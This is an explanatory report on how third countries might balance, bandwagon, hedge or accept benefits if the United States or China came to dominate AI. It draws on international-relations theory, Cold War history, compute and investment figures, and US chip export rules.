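# How middle powers and developing countries would respond to one state's dominance in AI

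## What AI dominance by one state would mean for everyone else

Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other governments buy access to those systems, regulate their use, or fund smaller ones of their own. If either country pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch it, every other government would have to decide whether to side with it, resist it, keep its options open, or take a share of whatever gains it chose to hand out.

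Any account of how other governments would respond to one state's dominance in AI is a conditional forecast, separate from the question of how they should respond. No state dominates AI today, so governments' conduct in 2025 and 2026 is only indirect evidence of how they would act if one did. The forecast also doesn't assume which state would dominate. American dominance looks more likely on current figures, but under Chinese dominance a different set of friends and opponents would face the same choice.

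### What a leading state would control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets a fixed legal threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both build general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both companies below that threshold, based on outside estimates.

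To train an AI model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do this arithmetic. AI chips are processors specialised for this work, and data centres are the buildings that house them by the thousand and supply electricity and cooling. Training uses a huge amount of compute once, while running the finished model uses a little for every answer, so a country's stock of chips also limits how many people or automated tasks its models can serve at a time.

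Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit), after 3.3-fold growth each year since 2022. At that pace, a country that bought no chips for a year would lose more than two thirds of its share of the total. Sales are still growing, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubling about every nine months.

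Most users never possess the model they use. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the company's chips compute the answers. A government with legal authority over the company or the building can order it to stop serving a given country, leaving customers there without a working model. This is revocable access, meaning use of another state's AI that its government can end at will. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says this exposes a country's economic and political systems, not just its technology, to decisions made elsewhere. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the firms themselves could also cut weaker states off in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Neither governments nor firms can cut off access this way to a model with open weights, whose parameters are published for anyone with the hardware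 to run, once somebody has downloaded it, though the best open models trail the best closed ones.

### A lead, dominance and decisive strategic advantage

A state has a lead when its AI is better or more plentiful than anyone else's, but others can still match it or work around it. A lead becomes AI dominance when, together with control over who may use AI, it is so large that no other state or coalition can match or block it. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, in which the leader can impose its will on all others and keep that position. The leading state is the one that has dominance or is about to gain it, and a third country is any state other than the leading state and its chief rival.

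A government that only leads in AI can deny customers access to its models, but they can turn to a rival and accept a somewhat weaker one. If one state dominates, no other seller has a comparable model, so a refusal does lasting harm and the threat of one may be enough to win concessions.

Dominance would also let the leader outgrow everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that capable AI agents rival a skilled workforce, so a country can turn capital into labour by buying chips, and its economic power comes to depend on the quality of its models and the number of chips that run them. Anton Leicht, a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment, argues in the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that the owners of frontier AI pull further ahead while other countries stay customers, with little to bargain with if the dominant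 power one day wants a resource or a military base. Even without any hostile act by the leader, a third country could grow richer every year while its trade and goodwill mattered less to the leader.

A state would need a decisive strategic advantage to coerce the rest of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the argument that AI could supply one. In this argument, AI systems take over most AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. AI may even ease a shortage of chips by speeding up their design and production. A small lead then grows, because the better system also improves faster. The leader uses its systems to develop cyberweapons, drone swarms and missile defence until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. It could then shut down every other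 AI programme by threat or by force. Each step depends on the one before, and the whole argument assumes that the leader keeps control of its own systems, an assumption many experts reject. Others, whom the paper groups under the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to automate a great deal of work without giving any state military dominance over the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI could give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, but the distinction might matter little to a country with no nuclear weapons and no ally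 willing to use them on its behalf. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain either advantage, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, which is one reason dominance might never arrive.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that AI would end nuclear deterrence. They told 80,000 Hours that deterrence rests on a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. To overcome it, a state leading in AI would have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Destroying the whole arsenal would be hard because submarines are difficult to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search covers tens of millions of square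 miles, and the hunted side can jam sensors or plant decoys that play recordings of a submarine. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed even one would still face devastating retaliation. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, but finding most of them was not enough to remove the threat of a second strike.

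Winter-Levy uses Russia to show what nuclear deterrence can achieve. The American economy is some 15 times larger than Russia's, yet Washington still cannot dictate to Moscow on matters that Moscow cares about enough. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff, with AI improving too quickly for opponents to adapt, could change this. Otherwise their case is persuasive but narrow. An arsenal deters attacks on a state's territory or regime, but it cannot credibly force a foreign company to serve a model, and it does not slow another economy's growth. Even a nuclear-armed third country could therefore be denied access to AI models and decline relative to other economies.

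### How far the world of late 2026 is from dominance

The United States is far ahead in AI inputs such as chips and investment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips by the country where they end up. Two other Epoch AI pages track them by owner. *Hyperscalers control most compute* adds up the holdings of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers Chinese companies. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) counts investment by the home country of the firm that receives it.

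| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five firms alone) | just over 5%, smuggled chips excluded | at most 24% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| AI venture capital, 2025 | 75% | 5% | 20% (EU 6%, UK 5%) | OECD |

The gap in private funding has since widened. By about July 2026 American firms had raised some 88 per cent of the year's AI start-up funding, or $319 billion, most of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Crunchbase data in El Español's *Estados Unidos acapara casi el 90% de la financiación mundial* (2026). Chinese start-ups had raised over $33 billion, though this may include firms outside AI. Such comparisons somewhat understate China's investment because they leave out state money. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index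 Report* (2026) puts American private investment at 23 times China's but adds that Chinese government guidance funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

China's weakest point is chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute.

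The United States and China are much closer in model performance than in inputs. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford's index that the American lead was under three percentage points and that the top place had changed hands several times since February 2025. That figure is half a year old, and test scores don't measure how many copies of a model each country can afford to run. The narrow gap is still strong evidence against calling the present situation dominance. In this world, which Segal calls bipolar, a government that Washington turns away can go to a Chinese developer, and one that Beijing turns away can go to an American developer.

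He also warns that the two could leave everyone else, including the middle powers, permanently behind if frontier models keep demanding huge amounts of energy, compute and capital and become able to improve themselves. The compounding that the dominance doctrine describes could also widen the gap between the two leaders, and on present shares it would favour the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless calls the American lead fragile because the largest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 per cent of the country's output, while limited grid capacity, permit requirements and local opposition increasingly constrain them. A single Taiwanese foundry also makes most of the chips in those clusters. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both leaders, and Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as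 the United States.

### What third countries hold

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. For AI, Schwab and colleagues use the term for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say in how others deploy models. A broader definition covers any third country with enough wealth, technology or position to affect the leader's plans, but not enough to match the leader. This includes states whose influence comes from a factory or a gas field. For forecasting how a state will respond, the kind of asset it holds matters more than whether it counts as a middle power.

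Suppliers of key parts have the most direct leverage over a leading state. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, the largest chip foundry. How much leverage they have depends on which state leads. Export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, so a dominant China would probably have become dominant without them, and the Dutch would have less to withhold.

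The Gulf states offer capital and energy, and the United Arab Emirates used both to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre venture. Capital and energy are easier to find elsewhere than lithography machines, and the region is also vulnerable to conflict. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

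Large markets such as the European Union, India and Japan can set conditions for companies that sell to them, but they have used this power sparingly. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Of those outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which limit what the dominant state can force them to accept. Some countries have more than one source of leverage. India also has a very large market, and France also has a domestic AI developer and a vote on European rules.

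Most countries have none of these assets. Only 32 host data centres fit for advanced AI development and more than 150 have none, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). African firms in all sectors raised $494 million of the world's $170.9 billion in venture capital in the third quarter of 2026, and one Nigerian company raised half of the African total, according to KPMG figures in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). The same is true of much of the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. These countries often act together in the United Nations, and the poorest of them get their influence mainly from their numbers.

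### The responses open to them

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers specialise, align, share or hedge. These four paths overlap only partly with the responses a forecast has to distinguish.

| Response | Meaning | Nearest Chatham House path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing | The state builds up its own strength, or allies with others, to check the leader. In AI this could mean a jointly owned frontier model. | Share |
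| Soft balancing | The state checks the leader by diplomatic, legal and economic means, without military opposition. Strict rules for the leader's models in a large market are one form. | Share, in part |
| Bandwagoning | The state aligns with the leader, for safety or for a share of its gains. It usually gives up some dealings with the rival in return. | Align |
| Shelter | The state relies on an ally's AI for capabilities and protection that it does not build itself. Its access stays revocable, so it has to trust the ally. | Align |
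| Hedging | The state cooperates with the leader while keeping insurance against it. The insurance may be a second supplier, or AI latency: the ability to build or run near-frontier AI within a known time after losing access. | Hedge |
| Accepting benefit sharing | The state takes AI access, computing power, money or technology that the leader transfers to others. It need not take the leader's side, though the leader may attach conditions. | None |

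Chatham House wrote for governments that want more "sovereign AI", which in the strict sense means AI capacity that a state can run and direct without another state's permission. It argues that even the two superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient, so each path gives a state only some control and involves trade-offs.

A country specialises by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML. The paper's warning about letting such assets go is Britain's failure to keep the laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million. The table has no row for specialising because a government can use the leverage it gains in different ways. The Dutch government, for example, could use ASML to get better terms from the leader or to obstruct it.

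Aligning means committing to one superpower in exchange for access, as the Emirates did. Chatham House calls this a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide that access. Sharing means pooling money and rules with other states. The EU has gone furthest in this, though its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud services and frontier models. The paper's example of hedging is Japan, which rents American computing power and buys American models while also paying for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging takes expertise that few governments have, and mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all of them suspicious.

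All four paths assume there are two superpowers, and dominance by one would affect them differently. An aligned state could no longer threaten to change sides, and that threat is much of what protects it after the agreement is signed. A hedging state would lose its second frontier supplier and have to rely on open weights or its own reserves. Specialists would keep their leverage only as long as the leader needed the parts they supply, which may not be long if AI speeds up chip-making as the dominance doctrine assumes. Advice that is sound for 2026 may therefore be a poor guide under dominance, when governments would be choosing late and from fewer suppliers, and some would be acting out of fear.

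## Why weaker states balance, bandwagon or hedge

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential modern theorist of the balance of power, expected states to resist, or balance against, any country that grew too strong, because no world government protects them and each must look after its own survival. In his theory, it hardly matters who the strongest state is or what it wants, so an American lead in AI would provoke about as much resistance as a Chinese lead of the same size. Later scholars have disputed both his account of states' motives and his reading of history.

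### Balancing against threats

Stephen Walt argued that states react to threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. His argument has four premises:

1. A state risks its survival if it lets a potential hegemon (a state able to control the foreign policy of others) grow too strong to stop. To ally with the dominant power, Walt wrote in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence".
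2. Weaker partners are safer, because they cannot easily dominate their allies. A newcomer also has more influence among them.
3. Governments judge how dangerous a state is by its total power, its distance from them, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem, as Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, summarises the theory.
4. Balancing works best when the threatened state is strong enough to make a difference, allies are available and the outcome is still open.

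In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt argues that most threatened states will balance against the most dangerous state, which may not be the most powerful. He studied the alliances that Middle Eastern states made between 1955 and 1979 and concluded that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. He makes an exception for very weak states, which are more likely to bandwagon because they add little to a coalition and could fall before help arrived.

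An AI lead would affect the four parts of a threat differently. The leader's total power would visibly grow. Distance would matter less for cyberattacks than for armies. Outsiders would struggle to measure the leader's ability to attack, because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it. Governments would therefore have to rely heavily on perceived intentions. They would judge these by how the leader behaved while it still had a rival, but its conduct in 2026 may be a poor guide to how it would act without a rival.

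### Bandwagoning for profit

Randall Schweller objects that Walt was bound to find mostly balancing because he examined only states facing an external threat and defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger. This leaves out unthreatened states that join the stronger side to get something they want. Balancing requires large sacrifices and only protects what a state already has, whereas bandwagoning usually requires few and offers a gain.

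Schweller finds many examples of bandwagoning for profit in European history. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory. He also paid several German princes who had earlier opposed him. Napoleon won over Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg by enlarging them with land taken from tiny German states. In Schweller's account, the coalition that finally beat Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. Allies who are forced to join tend to leave at the first chance. Schweller picked these cases to illustrate his argument, so they show that bandwagoning for profit happens but not how often.

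Randall Schweller concludes in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994) that states choose allies mainly by whether their political goals are compatible. States satisfied with the existing order join the coalition defending it, even when that coalition is the stronger side, while dissatisfied states join a rising power that wants to change it. On this view, an American lead in AI would attract governments that are content with the existing order, and a Chinese lead would attract those that want to change it.

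Access to AI would be less secure than the rewards Napoleon gave. Bavaria became a kingdom under his protection and remained one after it changed sides in 1813. A government that aligned with an AI leader in return for revocable access could lose that access as soon as it changed sides. It would do better to ask for things that are hard to take back, such as chips on its own soil or a copy of the model's weights.

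Other critics say Walt overlooked domestic politics. Steven David and Deborah Larson argue that rulers of fragile states often align with a foreign power to survive threats at home. Such a ruler might value AI for surveillance and policing more than AI that would make the country richer. Walt's defenders reply that these states are weak by any measure, so his theory already implies that many of them will bandwagon. Both sides would predict that the leading AI state could recruit such governments by offering them little.

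### Hedging between the two

Many governments avoid choosing between balancing and bandwagoning. In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik studied how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. He defines hedging as responding to high stakes and great uncertainty with several policies whose effects are meant to offset one another. Some policies seek gains from the stronger state through trade, regular diplomacy and limited deference. Others prepare for the relationship to go wrong, through military ties with another power and diplomacy meant to stop any one power from dominating the region. Malaysia and Singapore both traded eagerly with China and kept defence links with the United States.

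Kuik names three conditions that make hedging possible: no immediate threat, no ideological divide that splits states into camps, and no all-out rivalry between the great powers. An intense AI race could remove the third condition, because each leading state might demand exclusive loyalty in exchange for access to its best models.

A state's power also affects whether it hedges. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, expect the strongest states in a region to balance against a potential hegemon and the weakest to hide or bandwagon. States in the middle would prefer to balance if the threat is high but often cannot, so they cooperate with the rising power and encourage others to oppose it. If many middle powers do this at once, few states are left to oppose the rising power.

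### Soft balancing and ordinary bargaining

When no military coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, some scholars looked for quieter forms of opposition. In *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), Robert Pape described soft balancing as the use of non-military measures to delay, frustrate and undermine aggressive American policies. For example, before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia opposed authorisation at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory. T. V. Paul, also in 2005, included informal security understandings and cooperation in international institutions in soft balancing, which could become open balancing if the United States grew more threatening.

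Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that states obstruct one another all the time for reasons unrelated to the balance of power. They examined the main supposed cases of soft balancing, including Russia's partnerships with China and India and its nuclear aid to Iran, and found that economic interests, regional security, policy disagreements and domestic politics explained them better than a wish to restrain American power. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, whom Kaufman and colleagues quote, call the behaviour "identical to traditional diplomatic friction".

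Brooks and Wohlforth's objection is strong, but it concerns motives and leaves open whether obstruction works. One way to detect soft balancing is to ask whether a government would act the same way towards a weaker country. European rules that apply equally to French and American developers look like ordinary regulation. A tax that rose with a developer's share of world computing power would be better evidence of soft balancing. Either could hinder the leader, but probably not by much, since the United States was able to invade Iraq without Turkey's support.

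### What the historical tests found

Balance-of-power theory grew out of European history, in which single states repeatedly tried and failed to dominate the continent. Kaufman and colleagues examined whether it also held elsewhere, in a book of eight studies of international systems outside modern Europe, from the Assyrian Empire, through Rome and ancient India and China, to East Asia before 1900. They asked whether power ended up balanced and, where it did not, whether states had at least tried to balance. The usual outcome across the eight cases, which span more than 2,000 years, was hegemony. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) report on these studies in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* and reject any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

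Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) describes a book's survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, in which balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. It also says that imperial China stayed pre-eminent in East Asia partly because it rarely tried to conquer Korea, Japan or Vietnam and gave them gifts in exchange for tribute. An AI leader that shared benefits and left other governments in place might likewise meet less resistance than one that demanded obedience.

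Kaufman and colleagues explain why balancing often fails. Independence from a hegemon is a collective good, so a state enjoys it whether or not it helped pay for it. Suppose ten equal countries consider funding a joint frontier model. Each would pay 1 per cent of its national income, each contribution would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, and success would be worth 10 per cent of income to every member. A country that contributes can expect to gain only 0.5 per cent of its income from its own contribution, half of what it paid, although the ten countries together gain the equivalent of 5 per cent of one country's income. Every member therefore has a reason to let the others pay. The dominant state can make matters worse by offering one or two members a private deal.

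Governments may also disagree about whom to oppose, because when there are two potential hegemons, weakening one may help the other win. For instance, a European government that obstructed American developers in 2026 might make Chinese dominance more likely. Europe escaped domination partly because strong outsiders, notably Russia and the United States, entered its politics. The AI competition already spans the whole world, so no such outsider remains.

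### Whether an AI leader is more like a land power or a sea power

Europe's history of balancing may be typical only of continents with large armies. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) analysed five centuries of great-power alliances and found that states often balanced against leading land powers in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power in the global system. As naval and economic power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with it more often than against it, and in larger groups.

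Levy and Thompson's explanation is that armies can cross a border, seize land and remove a government, while sea powers mostly want markets. Other states may resent a sea power's terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more. They may also want the sea power's protection against a neighbour, or a share in the trade it secures. The study covers great powers, however, so applying it to middle powers and small states is an extrapolation.

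The same reasoning may explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. Nuno Monteiro notes in *Unrest Assured* that two decades after the Soviet collapse, the country accounted for close to half of the world's military spending. Its defence research budget alone equalled 80 per cent of China's total defence spending. French leaders openly wanted a world with several centres of power, yet France remained an American ally. Walt argues that no coalition formed because most states did not see the United States as a threat, while Brooks and Wohlforth think its lead was too large for anyone to overcome. All these explanations fit this single case, so it cannot show which is right. China has since built up its military, which is the kind of response Waltz expected.

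Which explanation is right affects whether a threatening AI leader would face a coalition even when far ahead. It would if distance and apparent restraint kept others from balancing, but not if the size of the lead deterred them.

An AI leader that mainly sold access to its models would at first resemble a sea power. It would want customers, occupy no territory and offer services that others valued, so most states would probably trade with it and many would ally with it. If it acquired cyberweapons or drone swarms that could disable a country from afar, it would become more like a land power, because it could threaten governments themselves. Other states would therefore have good reasons to cooperate while resistance could still work, and by the time the leader threatened them, it might be too strong to balance against.

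How weaker states respond also depends on which country leads. Oceans separate the United States from most of the countries that might oppose it, and many of those countries are already its allies. China has land borders with 14 countries and territorial disputes with several neighbours, so an AI lead would add to existing fears. Japan or Vietnam would have stronger reasons to balance against a leading China than against a leading United States. Brazil or Nigeria, far from both, might see little difference.

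The same conduct can count as evidence for either theory. If Vietnam joined an American AI leader out of fear of China, Walt would call this balancing against the nearer threat. Kaufman and colleagues count an alliance with a potential hegemon against a regional rival as bandwagoning, because it makes the strongest state stronger. A forecast that most countries will "balance" is therefore of little use unless the forecaster names the state they would balance against.

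### Bargaining between two patrons

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for the support of much weaker countries. Twenty-nine Asian and African governments met at Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955. They included communist China and some members of Western alliances, such as Pakistan and Turkey. The Non-Aligned Movement held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961 with 25 full members, including India, and asked members to stay out of the superpowers' military alliances. Neither meeting created a force that could check a superpower. Weaker countries could bargain mostly because each superpower feared losing them to the other.

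Egypt took this bargaining furthest. In 1955 its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, bought Soviet-bloc arms through Czechoslovakia. Three months later the United States offered $56 million and Britain $14 million towards the first stage of a high dam on the Nile at Aswan, and the World Bank planned to lend $200 million. The United States withdrew its offer in July 1956, after Egypt had recognised communist China, and Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company a week later. The Soviet Union agreed in 1958 to finance the dam's first stage and later paid towards the second. Accepting Soviet money for the dam did not end American aid to Egypt, which included large amounts of wheat in these years.

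According to Schweller, Walt found that economic and military aid on its own had relatively little effect on alliance choices in the Middle East. Egypt expelled most of its Soviet military advisers in 1972 and moved towards the United States soon afterwards, even though the Soviet Union had helped build the Aswan High Dam and supplied arms for years. Walt's finding is compatible with Schweller's emphasis on rewards, because aid can buy a vote or the use of a port without changing a country's broader goals. A state that led in AI could likewise subsidise access for dozens of countries and still lose their support if a rival offered something they wanted more.

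Finland had much less choice because it shared a long border with the Soviet Union. It had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, losing territory but avoiding occupation. In 1947 it declined American aid under the Marshall Plan, and in 1948 it signed a treaty promising to resist any attack by Germany or its allies through Finnish territory. Finnish leaders then avoided offending Moscow in foreign policy, and newspapers often censored themselves. In return, Finland kept its elections and market economy and gradually gained access to Western European trade. It accommodated a stronger neighbour without becoming its satellite, partly because the wars had shown how difficult an occupation would be.

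Economists have also measured what a small country's support was worth. Most members of the United Nations Security Council serve two-year terms, so Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), could compare the aid a country received while it held a seat with the aid it received in other years. American aid rose by 59 per cent during membership, and UN development aid by 8 per cent. A typical developing country received about $16 million more a year from the United States, and about $45 million more in years when the Council's decisions mattered most. Aid fell back soon after the term ended, which strongly suggests that donors were paying for influence rather than responding to need.

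### What happened when one patron vanished

The closest historical parallel to losing the second of two AI suppliers comes from the late Cold War. In November 1990 Yemen, then on the Security Council, voted against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait. The United States soon cut about $70 million in aid. The Soviet Union had voted for the resolution and was too weak to replace the aid. Twenty years earlier, a government in Yemen's position could have asked Moscow for compensation, or used that possibility to make Washington hesitate.

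Countries that depended on Soviet support fared worse. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993 as subsidised oil and its main export market disappeared. Western donors' official development aid also fell, from 0.33 per cent of their combined national income in 1992 to 0.22 per cent in 1997. Budget pressures in donor countries contributed, so the end of the rivalry cannot explain the whole decline.

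In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Thad Dunning studied sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found a small positive association between aid and democracy, but only from 1987 onwards. He argues that Western donors could not credibly threaten to cut off an undemocratic government while it could turn to the Soviet Union. Democracy was spreading in many places at the time, so aid was only one possible cause. An AI leader with no rival would also find it easier to attach conditions to access, and those conditions would not have to benefit the population.

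Finland had seen the Soviet Union as a danger. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Finland lost a large export market and went into a deep recession, but it also became free to join the European Union in 1995. The Finnish case suggests that if a feared neighbour's AI programme collapsed, a country could have more freedom to choose its alignment, even though only one AI leader would remain. Whether the country was better off would depend on how that leader used its position.

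### The conditions for each response

Four conditions account for most of these differences. A state needs time before dominance is complete, because a coalition or a domestic AI programme takes years to build. It needs a second supplier to make its threat to leave credible. It needs allies for any project too large for its own budget. Finally, it needs something the leader wants and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a vote, a port or a vital component.

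| Response | What makes it possible | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing | Enough time, and allies who pay their share | The lead becomes too large, or the leader buys off members |
| Soft balancing | A market, territory or consent that the leader needs | The leader can do without it or can punish refusal |
| Bandwagoning for profit | Something useful to offer while the contest is still open | The leader has won and no longer needs to pay |
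| Bandwagoning for safety | The leader's willingness to accept the state | The leader turns on its own follower |
| Shelter | An ally with a lasting reason to keep supplying AI | The ally's interests or government change |
| Hedging | A second supplier, or time to build a reserve | The rival drops out, or both sides demand exclusive loyalty |
| Accepting benefit sharing | The leader's willingness to give | The leader stops giving or sets unacceptable conditions |

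Bandwagoning for safety and accepting benefits require the least from a weak state, so they remain available longest, but they also leave it with the least control over what happens next. Shelter falls between these options and hedging. It can end abruptly even between close allies, as when Congress ended Britain's access to American atomic research in 1946.

### One country under a growing lead

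An imaginary democracy of 40 million people lies on the western Pacific coast. It has no nuclear weapons. It has a defence treaty with the United States, and China is its largest trading partner. One of its companies makes a chemical that American and Chinese chip factories need and would take at least three years to replace.

If the United States had a narrow lead, with Chinese models about six months behind, hedging would be the country's best policy. It could buy American models for its ministries, run Chinese open-weight models where they were cheaper and sell the chemical to both sides. Losing access to American models would set it back by about six months, so it could refuse many American demands. If China were narrowly ahead, the country would still hedge, but it would rely on American models for defence, despite their somewhat worse performance, because it fears its neighbour.

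Suppose the American lead then widened to two years. Washington might offer the country priority access if it stopped selling the chemical to China. The country would have the most to gain from a deal at this point, because its choice could still affect the contest and the United States could not yet replace the country's supplies. Schweller's theory predicts that it would sign. It should ask for chips and model weights on its own territory, since promises of future service could lapse once the contest was over. Joining a coalition against the United States would mean opposing its own protector, with partners that were mostly American allies too.

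A two-year Chinese lead would make balancing much more likely, because the country would face a nearby and growing threat and would already have a powerful ally. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union could pool chips, money and researchers to catch up, and the country could withhold its chemical from China. Beijing would try to divide them with trade offers and retaliation. Some governments far from China would probably take the offers, but the coalition would have a better chance than any coalition against the United States because its main alliances already exist.

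Once dominance was complete, the chemical would protect the country for at most three years, the time the leader would need to replace it. Under American dominance, the country would probably keep its treaty, accept whatever access Washington offered and try to write its rights into law while Washington still needed the chemical. Under Chinese dominance, it would be more afraid but could no longer balance, because the United States would have fallen too far behind to supply a substitute for Chinese AI. The country might then do what Finland did after 1948, when it deferred to the Soviet Union in foreign policy to preserve self-government at home. Finland, however, could trade with a wealthy Western bloc, and the Soviet leadership was occupied elsewhere.

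## What the United States and China offer third countries

In late 2026, a government that wants advanced AI can buy American chips, rent American models, borrow from China to build a data centre, or download a Chinese model for free. The United States and China are competing for the same customers, so their terms are probably more generous than those a single dominant state would offer. These terms are still the best evidence of what either country would ask for in return if it became dominant.

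### American chips, from quotas to licences

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and export controls, describes it as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. The other 120 or so countries could each buy up to about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. A government could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, were in this capped group.

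American cloud companies with a general authorisation could build beyond the caps, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Buyers who accepted the security conditions would get the best American models and the large chip clusters needed to train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

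Of all American policies, this one best indicates the terms that a dominant United States might set. Such caps work only if the capped countries have no better supplier. Poland's place in the middle tier suggests that even a treaty ally could not count on full access.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, and called it burdensome. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that allies had also objected. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. According to Holland & Knight (2026), exporters were still asking in June 2026 whether they were subject to an older licence requirement that the rule had moved to a different section.

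The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will reach Chinese users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

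In the five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if their suppliers file reports. A Malaysian firm in Johor therefore needs a US licence for the same chips that an American firm there can install without one. A country can end up hosting a lot of computing power that its own companies do not control.

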